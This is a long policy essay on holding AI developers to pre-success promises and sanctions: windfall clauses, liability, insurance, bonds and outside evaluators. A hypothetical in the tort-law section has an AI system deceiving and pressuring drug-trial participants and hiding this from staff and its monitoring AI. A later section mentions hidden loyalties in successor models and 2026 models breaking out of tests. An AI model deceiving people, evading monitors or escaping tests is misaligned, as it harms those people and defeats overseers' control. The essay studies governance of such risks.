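Much of the pressure on these companies came from rivals. Musk, who put OpenAI's founding promises before a jury, owns a competing company, and OpenAI's lawyer called his suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Public First could outspend Leading the Future partly because Anthropic wanted stricter rules than some of its competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI also took opposite sides on a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety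 Bill*. This fits the model by Glaeser and colleagues, in which a rival may defeat a company that its customers cannot.

The relatively encouraging record of 2026 depends on no developer being far ahead. If one company pulled away, the others might have too little money to fund opposition to it in an election or a three-week trial, or they might want to be its customers.

The chipmaker Nvidia, which has fewer serious rivals than any AI developer, gives some idea of how a government treats a company it can hardly replace. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a personal relationship that had raised security concerns, and its shares lost roughly $1 trillion within days. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but the president and vice-president pressed the directors to do so, and he returned to the job 11 days after resigning. Lau and colleagues also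 relay a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating one of Nvidia's major customers for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in late November it restricted exports to that customer.

Huang's case concerned his private conduct, so it is weak evidence of how a state would judge a dangerous launch. The matter continued after the president helped him. The reinstatement strengthened support in both parties for tighter limits on chip sales, and Huang was due to testify before House and Senate panels in early December.

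## Whether a promise made before success can bind the winner

A developer that wanted people to trust it could promise, while it was still weak, to accept a review or give up part of its winnings once it was strong. The promise might be sincere, but it would fall due when nobody could make the developer keep it any longer.

### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Political scientists call this the *commitment problem* and have studied it mostly in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight when war destroys things that both sides could have kept under a settlement. His answer is partly that states hide their strength and resolve in order to bargain better, and partly that a state may be unable to bind itself to a settlement it would like to make. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising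 state that would gladly promise not to exploit its neighbour later. The neighbour would gladly accept, but both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates, so the neighbour may attack while it still can.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several kinds of bargaining breakdown to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Roughly, bargaining fails if, from one round to the next, the amount the rising side could win by fighting grows by more than the two sides save by staying at peace.

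Suppose two countries share a river worth 100, of which 10 comes in this year and 90 later. A war in any year destroys 10, and the winner takes the rest. This year each country has an even chance of winning, so each expects 45 from a war, and both would rather split the river equally. But next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 72 from a war (nine-tenths of the remaining 80), so it will accept nothing less, leaving its neighbour at most 18 of the 90. Even if the rising country hands over all of this year's 10, the neighbour gets at most 28, so it does better to fight now for an expected 45. The rising country's expected gain from war grows by 27, while peace saves only 10. If its chance of winning rose only to 60%, that gain would grow by 3, the neighbour could get as much as 52, and there would be no reason to fight.

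A government that can still stop an AI developer is in a similar position. Suppose blocking the hypothetical firm's launch is worth 60 to the public, and the firm offers to pay 100 after it succeeds. Both sides would gain if the firm paid. But if the successful firm could escape any payment by spending 30, nobody could make it pay more than 30. If it can also pay 10 in advance, its offer is worth 40, which is less than 60, so the government should block the launch.

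The comparison with war is imperfect because no court stands above two states, whereas a company signs contracts that courts can, for now, enforce. A government may also want the system too much to block anything. If the makers are states, the theory applies directly, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. For a company, the question is whether those contracts could still be enforced after it succeeds.

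### The windfall clause

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested a contract in which a firm would promise to give humanity as a whole everything it earned above some enormous sum, perhaps a trillion dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report that OpenAI helped to fund, works out the idea in detail. It defines a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of world output, currently a little over $1 trillion, and uses a scale like that of an income tax to illustrate how much a firm might give away.

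| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

On this scale, a firm that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would give away $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. In 2018 Apple would have owed nothing, and Saudi Aramco would have been the only company in the second band.

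Signing a windfall clause early costs a firm very little, because it will probably never earn a windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing to bring immediate goodwill from employees, customers and governments. Signing becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely, so the firms closest to winning will be the least willing to sign. The small payments in the 1% band would test the arrangement while little was at stake, and would make it harder for a firm to claim later that it had never meant the promise to bind it.

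Careful and reckless winners would pay the same under a windfall clause, so it is not a penalty. It could still deter some gambles by shrinking the prize. For the earlier maker with assets of $200 billion and a prize of $2,000 billion, a clause that reliably took half the prize would lower the *q* needed to deter it from 0.90 to about 0.81. That is a modest improvement, and it depends on the winner reliably paying.

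Some ways of avoiding the clause are easy to block. A firm might move its profits to a subsidiary, but the clause can cover subsidiaries. It might sell its system to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that other loopholes will remain, and that a firm with large obligations under the clause might be powerful enough to subvert enforcement. They suggest choosing stable courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the legal fees of the organisation that collects the money, and giving that organisation access to any AI that could help the firm in court.

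### A million to one

Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who later co-led a safety team at OpenAI, objected in 2020 that the contract would have to survive an attack of unprecedented size. A firm that earned $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape its obligations for that year alone. The drafters must work long before then, while the windfall is a remote possibility. Leike thought $10 million, a millionth of what the firm could spend, would be an insanely high budget for them.

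He looked for precedents and found nothing close. American states made the tobacco companies pay $206 billion over 25 years, but the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. In a much more lopsided case, McDonald's sued two campaigners, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, for libel. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years and the company allegedly spent several million dollars, a ratio still below a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, though the judge upheld some of their claims.

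Leike's $10 trillion fits Bostrom's version of the clause, in which the firm gives up everything above $1 trillion. The same firm would owe roughly $2 trillion on the scale O'Keefe and colleagues propose, given a world economy of about $117 trillion, and the ratio would still be 200,000 to one.

One reply is that once a firm has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars adds little in court, because the result depends on the judge and the facts. This is a good reply if the firm spends its money only on lawyers, but it doesn't address a firm that spends money on legislators, or one that has leverage without spending anything because it runs the state's tax software.

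Leike's ratio also compares the firm's budget after the windfall with the drafters' budget before it. An organisation with a claim to $2 trillion could probably find backers after the windfall, since lawyers will work for a share of a sum like that. Rival firms and foreign governments might also want to see the claim paid. It would help if a single organisation held the claim, because millions of separate beneficiaries would each leave the suing to somebody else. But money raised later can't fix a gap in a contract the firm has already signed, so the drafting remains the weak point.

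### What an English court could order

A firm might also break its promise before it earned the windfall. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a law student's unfinished series on how the clause would fare in different legal systems, concludes that English courts could offer no satisfactory remedy. (The series recommends asking an experienced barrister to check this.)

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages. English courts award them only for losses that both parties, when they signed, could have seen as "not unlikely" to follow, and they disregard chances that are merely speculative. Suppose a firm quietly sells its most promising system to a company that has not signed, several years before the system would have earned $5 trillion a year. The collecting organisation would lose a chance of receiving $488 billion a year. If the judge put that chance at 1%, the loss would be about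 $4.9 billion a year. If the judge thought the chance fanciful, the loss would be nothing, and the firm would argue for this outcome while holding most of the evidence.

A court can also order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call *specific performance*. English courts normally refuse if damages would be adequate, and a judge may well think they are for a promise to pay money. They also refuse if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A firm that breaks its promise by selling to such a buyer may therefore also prevent the court from ordering it to perform.

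The claim is much stronger once the windfall has arrived, because the windfall is no longer speculative. Even then, the firm may find it cheaper to refuse to pay. Suppose it owes $100 billion. If it refuses, it spends $5 billion on lawyers and has a 40% chance of having to pay anyway, so refusing costs $45 billion on average. With the same legal costs, it would pay willingly only if its chance of losing in court were above 95%.

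Becker's remedy for patchy enforcement was a heavier penalty. In this example, the contract would have to make a firm that lost in court pay about $238 billion instead of $100 billion. A judge might not allow that, because English courts strike out a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in the contract. Making a losing firm also pay the other side's legal costs, say another $5 billion, would raise the average cost of refusing only from $45 billion to $47 billion. It would still be useful, because it lets claimants sue who otherwise couldn't afford to.

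A firm that obeyed the letter of the clause but defeated its purpose might still breach the general duty of good faith in American contract law. English courts have traditionally disliked such duties and read them narrowly, so *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the purpose at the start of the contract and listing as many forbidden manoeuvres as the developer will accept.

Competition law might void the promise. If many developers signed and publicly urged each other to do so, the British regulator could treat this as a "concerted practice", an informal arrangement that weakens competition, and the firms would then be free to abandon their obligations. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely but serious enough to guard against, and advises signatories not to publicise the clause heavily. That advice is awkward because firms would sign early mainly for the goodwill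 that publicity brings.

### Handing over the shares first

To reduce the risk that a winner will not pay later, a firm could issue a special class of shares to a trustee when it signs the promise. The shares would be almost worthless unless the firm earned a windfall. After a success the trustee would already own part of the winnings, so to keep everything the firm would have to take property from the trustee instead of merely failing to pay. English courts are also more willing to order a party to perform its promise when the thing promised is irreplaceable, and they treat some company shares as irreplaceable. If the trustee could sell the shares, investors with their own lawyers would have a reason to enforce the claim.

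Dilution can also reduce the value of shares. If a firm's later shares were exempt from the clause, it could keep issuing them until the affected shares were about 1% of the total. O'Keefe and colleagues want the shares to carry no votes, so the trustee could not vote to stop this and would have to go back to court.

The contract could also let a panel of experts value any loss, and English courts rarely set aside such decisions. This would avoid relying on a sceptical judge, but a developer would want sceptics on the panel, and it would know more about its own prospects than any panel member.

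### If rivals believe the promise

If rivals believe a promise, it can change behaviour long before anyone has to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system avoids disaster if it wins. A firm's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest firm wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

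Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and each thinks a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. In the model, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which is its lead divided by its dislike of losing (0.5), so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose both firms have pledged about 65% of the prize to the same good causes, and each values a dollar given to these causes at 80 cents. Losing is less bad, because most of the prize goes to those causes whoever wins. The rival has less reason to neglect safety, and the leader can be fully safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 of the full prize, although it gives most of the money away.

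Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and more often as the race becomes more dangerous. A firm that learned during the race that it was ahead would seldom want to leave, though it might want a smaller pledge. They conclude that the promise is credible, but they test only whether firms would stay until the end of the race. After winning safely, the leader in the example would get 1 by keeping everything and 0.87 by paying, and Bova and colleagues assume that it pays. They acknowledge that a winner might become able to disrupt legal proceedings, and answer that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit, but this does not show that firms would find one. If the rival expects the winner to keep everything, the pledge has no effect and the leader goes back to a safety level of 0.4.

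In the example, the winner's temptation to break its promise is only 0.13 because it rather likes the causes. This suggests that a clause paying for things the founders already cared about would be easier to enforce than one paying their critics, though it would also leave the founders with more of the influence the clause is supposed to spread.

### What became of real pledges

No leading AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it set up its profit-making arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. OpenAI reportedly later changed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have multiplied it by about six within a decade. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the cap and gave everybody ordinary shares.

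OpenAI explained publicly why it wanted to remove its cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted conventional shares. In May 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong ones. The need for money was a real reason, since a rival without a cap could offer investors more. Altman's argument is weaker, because if no company is likely to earn a windfall, a cap on windfalls costs investors very little and they would have had little reason to want it removed.

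The non-profit received a stake of about 26% in OpenAI, worth some $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. It is probably better off than under the old structure if OpenAI does merely well, because that structure paid investors first, but probably worse off if OpenAI succeeds on the scale that the profit cap was meant for.

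Another of OpenAI's promises, that its non-profit would control the business, survived at least formally. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended that control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, but the talks did not save the profit cap. The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, which gave them more leverage than Elon Musk, who sued over the founding promises too late.

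OpenAI has already failed to keep a smaller promise. In July 2023 it said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, co-led by Leike, that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. Leike resigned the same month.

Anthropic made its best-known pledge in September 2023, when it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would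 not have helped anyone.

This is a serious reason, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is needed only when pausing would hurt the company. The remaining pledge applies when the company is well ahead, which is when outsiders would find it hardest to enforce. In late 2026 Anthropic had no such lead over OpenAI, so the pledge hardly applied, and nobody outside the company could have required the six-week delay it chose in December.

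The earlier policy had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that the policy prescribed for more dangerous models, though the company had loosened one of the security requirements a few days earlier.

These companies changed their promises under pressure from rivals and investors, so their record is only indirect evidence about a winner. A winner would need investors' money less and worry less about being overtaken, so it might find a promise easier to keep. But keeping it would also mean giving up much more, and fewer people would be able to complain if the winner broke it.

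Promises that cost little have a better record. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had made a far more expensive pledge, to give away 80% of their wealth. At the price of the first share sale, that would be nearly $120 billion. The founders alone will decide whether to pay, unless they have signed the shares over to somebody who can sue for them.

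## Sanctions and checks that do not wait for the outcome

A founder who signs shares over to a trustee gives up the choice of what to do with them while she is still willing to. Penalties and checks on the makers of transformative AI can work the same way if they bind a maker early. They can be compared by whether they act before the maker gains power, whether they need the maker's cooperation afterward, and who could undo them.

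### Fining the near miss

No court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the maker or destroys the legal system. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes collecting damages earlier, when a maker causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

In his example, a company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. When the system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer harm worth $100,000, for a total of $10 million in ordinary compensation. The jury also concludes that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20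 million in *punitive damages*, damages on top of the victim's own loss.

Weil would combine this with strict liability because courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. In Filan's 2024 podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil draws a comparison with a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a heavy car. Similarly, it would ask whether a developer had used the usual safety techniques, but not whether the developer should have built the system at all.

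Weil's scheme can reach a maker whose gamble is succeeding, which ordinary liability cannot, because a near miss does harm small enough to pay for and leaves victims who can sue. In the earlier notation, *q* becomes the chance that a near miss happens multiplied by the chance that a court then collects. If the court would take everything, the example maker with assets of $200 billion and a prize of $50 billion holds back when *q* is above 0.11. For a prize of $500 billion, *q* has to be above 0.68, and very few launches are that likely to come visibly close to disaster.

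The award also has to grow as near misses become rarer. If a near miss is certain, $2 billion covers the risk in the clinical trial. If the chance is one in ten, the jury would have to award $20 billion to keep the maker's expected liability at $2 billion. At one in a thousand, the award would be $2 trillion, which no developer could pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

When Weil summarised his proposal online, a commenter doubted that it would deter anything except small incidents. The commenter thought it would deter even those only if the offender did not "attain control of the future" before the courts had finished with an enormous case in the middle of a crisis. Weil endorsed one version of this concern, replying that the scheme would work badly where decision-makers expect near misses to be rare. He repeats the concession in *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024).

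It is a large concession, because the most dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without fixing their causes. Weil's answer is to impose the heaviest punitive damages for harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Weil's reply does not address the commenter's point about speed, because the cases could take too long even if near misses were common. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims are settled before then. Weil argues that companies respond to the expectation of liability rather than the award itself, so he wants legislatures to announce the rule in advance. But a company would not expect to pay if it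 expected to be untouchable by the time of the judgment.

Weil's rule is far from current law. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, it would have let Hugging Face sue OpenAI for its own losses and ask a jury to add the expected cost of what such models might have done elsewhere. Under existing law, Hugging Face would have to prove malice or recklessness to get any punitive damages. The United States Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the constitution, and the award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change these rules on their own, though a legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill he helped design, would make a smaller change. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), the bill would make the developer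 pay when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and no user or intermediary intended or could have foreseen it.

More basically, Trout worries that damages for a risk that never materialised send such a noisy signal that companies might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety. Weil defends these damages by arguing that every method of controlling AI needs some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed.

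### Compulsory insurance

An insurer collects its premium before the launch, whether the maker later succeeds or fails, so success does not weaken the sanction. A maker that must buy full insurance faces the whole cost of a failure. The example maker with a prize of $50 billion would therefore run its $30 billion tests and then launch, just as it would if it could pay for the harm itself.

Weil recommends requiring developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not get an affordable policy, or persuade its investors to put up the money instead, could not deploy the system. This also helps when developers are overconfident, because the insurer's estimate of the danger replaces their own.

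Insurers do not sell enough cover. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. The premium for that much would be $1 billion, which would reduce the example maker's expected gain from $25 billion to $24 billion, so it would still launch without testing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million and that specialised AI policies offer at most $25 to $50 million. Insurers are also withdrawing, and by April 2026 state commissioners had approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

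Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much the operator of an American reactor could owe after an accident, required operators to insure themselves up to that limit, and left most of the remaining risk with the public. Trout proposes something similar for the most advanced AI. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, whether or not it had been careful. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would discourage AI development without making developers more careful.

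Insurance might not lead the example maker to run safety tests if its liability is capped too low. With a cap of $200 billion, the premium would be $20 billion without tests and $2 billion with them, and that saving is too small to justify spending $30 billion on testing. With a cap of $300 billion, the maker would run the tests, because it would expect to gain $16.5 billion with them and $15 billion without. The right cap depends heavily on what safety costs.

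The nuclear industry also has ways to discipline operators before an accident happens. The insurers pool their money, so they do not compete for customers by asking fewer questions, and they send specialised engineers to inspect the plants. The utilities also formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed over unsafe conduct by sending their board and the federal regulator the warnings the two men had ignored. It did not have to prove a loss in court.

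Weil thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will make developers more careful. Insurers have sold policies against hacking for more than two decades, but they mostly judge a customer's security by questionnaire and set premiums by its revenue or industry, so a firm that improves its security often pays no less. They also bring in lawyers soon after an incident, partly to keep evidence away from later plaintiffs. An AI insurer might likewise protect its customer from lawsuits without making anyone safer.

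Insurance does not remove the need for liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably will not work alone. An insurer covers what its customer might owe, so a developer that could never owe anything would pay almost nothing for cover.

### Fees and deposits

The state could charge developers for the risk they create. Under Trout's plan, they would pay the government a fee for every large training run, and the government would act as insurer of last resort. The fees for nuclear plants depended only on power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with the same output. Trout would base the fees for AI on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward experts whose answers turn out to be more common than the respondents had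 predicted. In theory, honest answers then earn the best score if most of the other respondents are honest. A developer's own answer would not count towards its own fee. The income would help pay for safety research.

The plan charges every maker before anyone knows the result, much like the flat $100 billion charge that a regulator could impose in the earlier example. It is also rather fragile, because the industry would save billions by persuading a legislature to lower the fees, and the public would then be insuring the gamble for little money.

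A *bond* is a deposit that a company loses if it breaks the conditions. American law requires coal companies to post one before they start a surface mine, so that there is money to restore the land even if the company has gone out of business. An AI developer could similarly deposit money with a trustee and get it back only after reviewers had examined how it decided to launch.

Suppose the example maker with a prize of $50 billion deposits $100 billion. It holds back if it thinks its chance of losing the deposit after a success is above 28%, the same threshold as for a $100 billion fine. But delay now works against the maker, because a winner can avoid a fine by stalling but can recover a deposit only by satisfying the reviewers or seizing the money. If the deposit consists of shares in the maker, its value also rises with the maker's.

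A deposit is expensive for a young company that needs its money for chips, so requiring deposits may favour established developers. The safety of a deposit also depends on the trustee. A company that dominated the American government might get an American trustee to release the deposit, so it would be better to divide the money among trustees in several countries.

### Permits and fines for unsafe conduct

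A permit requirement blocks the launch until the maker satisfies whoever issues the permit. The maker has a strong reason to cooperate, since it needs the permit to succeed. Once it has succeeded, though, an official can do little about a permit that was granted too easily.

A regulator could make a permit conditional on insurance instead of simply granting or refusing it. In the interview with Filan, Weil suggested that the regulator could set the amount of insurance a system needs, and the developer could then launch if it found an insurer at a price it could afford. The regulator would have to estimate how much harm was possible, and the insurer would judge how likely it was.

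Fines for unsafe conduct apply whatever the outcome, but the regulator must act while the maker is still weak. The regulator can usually prove on launch day that a test was skipped. Fines must also be large enough to deter. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's 2025 law, SB 53, limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Glaeser and Shleifer's case for regulation assumed a fine at least as large as the cost of the precautions, and a precaution such as delaying a leading model's launch by a year costs far more than $1 million.

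### Holding the managers liable

Executives have less protection than their companies, because they may be replaceable even if the software is not. Food and drug law already punishes managers without requiring a victim. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent the violation, not that he intended it or that anyone had fallen ill. He was fined $250, but the same offence can carry up to a year in prison.

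An equivalent rule for AI would make it an offence to be in charge of a company that skipped a required test. The main proposal of 2026, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), is a model bill for American states that would instead impose strict liability on developers, including individuals who control them through "day-to-day managerial authority". It would exempt passive investors and board members who do not manage. Victims could recover full damages from any developer that contributed to the harm, and developers could no longer use contracts to make their customers bear the cost. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers now pass this cost to small firms that can hardly test or fix the models.

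The bill applies only after at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, $1 billion of damage within a year or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The directors of the hypothetical firm, whose launch killed nobody, would owe nothing. The bill would give them more to fear personally from failure, which helps if the company cannot pay the damages it owes, but individuals cannot pay for a million deaths either. Only a threat to their liberty or their careers would add much, and only if somebody could carry it out. An American president can pardon federal crimes but not state ones, which is a good reason to have both federal and state criminal penalties.

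### Several enforcers instead of one

Suppose any one reviewer has a 0.2 chance of holding the richest firm in the world to account. If five independent reviewers could each impose the full penalty, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 0.67 (1 − 0.8⁵). With six it would be 0.74, enough to deter the example maker from a $500 billion gamble. But if the same lobbying or dependence on the firm defeats all the reviewers together, the chance is still 0.2.

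Van der Merwe and colleagues think that many courts in different states may be harder to capture than one central agency, although they warn that rich companies can influence several courts and have long lobbied to limit lawsuits. Congress can also remove a whole set of enforcers at once, as it did when it protected the telephone companies. It has no such power over foreign courts, but Weil points out that a foreign judgment may be hard to enforce if the developer has few assets in that country. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Even without such treaties, a foreign court can threaten the developer's local sales and property.

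Private plaintiffs can sue without a prosecutor's permission. State laws passed in 2025 gave people new rights to sue over alleged AI harms, according to a January 2026 Law360 article. These rights are little use when a company takes a dangerous risk and happens to hurt nobody. The American False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, offers a partial solution. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. A similar law for AI could let an employee sue over a concealed test result even if nobody had been hurt. The employee would have a financial incentive to come forward, while an attorney general who needed the company's software might have no incentive to act.

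### Evaluators inside the firm

The case against the hypothetical firm depends on its testers' estimate of the danger. If only the firm has a copy, the best evidence may be lost. Outside evaluators working at a developer could see such estimates before the launch and send copies to regulators in several countries. A developer could expel the evaluators immediately after succeeding, but it could not take back the copies.

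The American nuclear regulator permanently stations its own inspectors at power plants. AI developers mostly admit outsiders by choice, as when the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model before its release. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a step towards making outside access a legal duty, but a developer could easily launch a model between annual audits. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify developers' safety claims, which would give insurers better evidence than a questionnaire.

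Evaluators with access may still lack independence. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that many leading researchers, the obvious people to hire as evaluators, have close professional and social ties to AI companies. They also point out that fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating or recording dangers. A duty to investigate would reduce that problem, as would a rule that counts an honest investigation in the company's favour.

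### AI systems that refuse

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought worry most about AI systems that would obey a usurper when soldiers and officials would not. They recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments and into the documents that set out how a model should behave. AI systems would have to follow the law, and those that do AI research would have to refuse to insert secret loyalties into their successors. Several independent groups would try to make the models break these rules, while auditors would check the models, their training data and the training code for hidden loyalties. They also want to spread decisions and access to AI capabilities among more people, so that no small group has sole control.

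An AI system that refuses to help would be more useful against a seizure of power than any lawsuit, because the refusal would take effect during the attempt and would not depend on courts surviving it. Weil otherwise prefers liability but thinks something like this is needed for governments, because officials respond more to political incentives than to damages paid by taxpayers.

Some of these checks already exist. In January 2026, Anthropic published principles that instruct its Claude models not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But whoever controls the training can remove such a rule, unless several people must approve every change and others can check the changes. Developers also cannot yet guarantee that a capable model will obey its rules. In 2026, for example, some models broke out of their tests.

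The instruction to "follow the law" is also ambiguous during a struggle for power, when it matters most. Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that a successful coup creates its own law, and an AI system that applied the same rule would start obeying the new rulers once they had won. Instructions would have to specify which constitution counts and what to do when courts and a president disagree. Refusing too broadly is also risky, because a lawful government might need the same system to defend itself against a coup. And refusal would do little to prevent a reckless launch that happens to turn out well, because such a launch may be legal.

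### What existed by late 2026

| Device | Acts before the maker gains power? | Needs the winner's cooperation? | Who could undo it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Only if the near miss comes early and the case is quick | Yes, to pay | Legislatures, higher courts | Proposed |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No | Legislatures, for later launches | Law for nuclear power, proposed for AI |
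| State fee for each training run | Yes | No | Legislatures, a captured agency | Proposed |
| Bond held by a trustee | Yes | No, if the trustee holds firm | Whoever controls the trustee | Law for coal mining |
| Permit | Yes | No | Legislatures, a captured agency | Law for new medicines and reactors |
| Fines for unsafe conduct | If the regulator is quick | Yes, to pay | Legislatures, a captured agency | Law for AI in the EU and some American states |
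| Personal liability of managers | If prosecutors are quick | No, while the state can arrest them | Legislatures, pardons | Law for food and medicines, proposed for AI |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Yes, to stay | The maker | Mostly voluntary, audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Yes, if built in early | No, unless it can retrain the system | Whoever controls the training | Company policy |

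The checks that require least from the winner are mostly law in older industries but only proposals for AI. The laws that already apply to AI rely mainly on reporting and on fines that a winner could easily pay. Governments can also intervene directly, as the American government did when it suspended Mythos 5, but that suspension depended on the officials in charge.

### The case against controls in advance

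A regulator that acts before a launch has to decide when it knows least. Weil thinks a prescriptive rule requires even more knowledge than a damages award, because the regulator must know what to do about the danger as well as how large it is. He doubts that government agencies can understand the most advanced models as well as the laboratories that build them do. Rules also tend to lock in the precautions known at the time, while a developer that must pay for all the harm it does has a reason to look for better ones.

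The case for relying mainly on liability has also been made in response to the European Union's draft AI Act. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the draft for trying to prevent harm through detailed rules for developers. It required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". (The final Act softened this with "to the best extent possible".) They objected that developers can identify errors only if they already know the truth, which also changes over time. The draft also required human supervisors, who they argued may be too slow or too few to catch rare mistakes. They expected companies to game such rules, and preferred penalties for harmful outcomes.

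Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability according to who can fix the problem. If a car park's camera stops recognising number plates because the country has changed their design, the developer should be responsible for updating it. If someone fools the camera with a false plate, the operator should bear the loss. When a system keeps learning from its users, as a chatbot may, the two would often share responsibility, and the developer could not use a contract to escape its part. This is a sensible way to deal with wrong answers and biased decisions, which happen often enough to correct, but it offers much less protection against a gamble that a company takes once. Kretschmer and colleagues do allow that society might ban some AI systems in advance, as it restricts nuclear technology.

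Defenders of *permissionless innovation* go further. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who popularised the phrase, argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society can usually deal with any problems later, including through the courts. He would stop an invention only if there were a strong case that it will do serious harm. The worst fears about new technologies have often proved wrong, which supports his view. But his approach works only if problems can still be dealt with later, and according to the argument about successful AI makers, later would be too late. He could reply that nobody has yet made such a case against a particular system, though in the example of the invented firm, the testers' own estimate would provide one.

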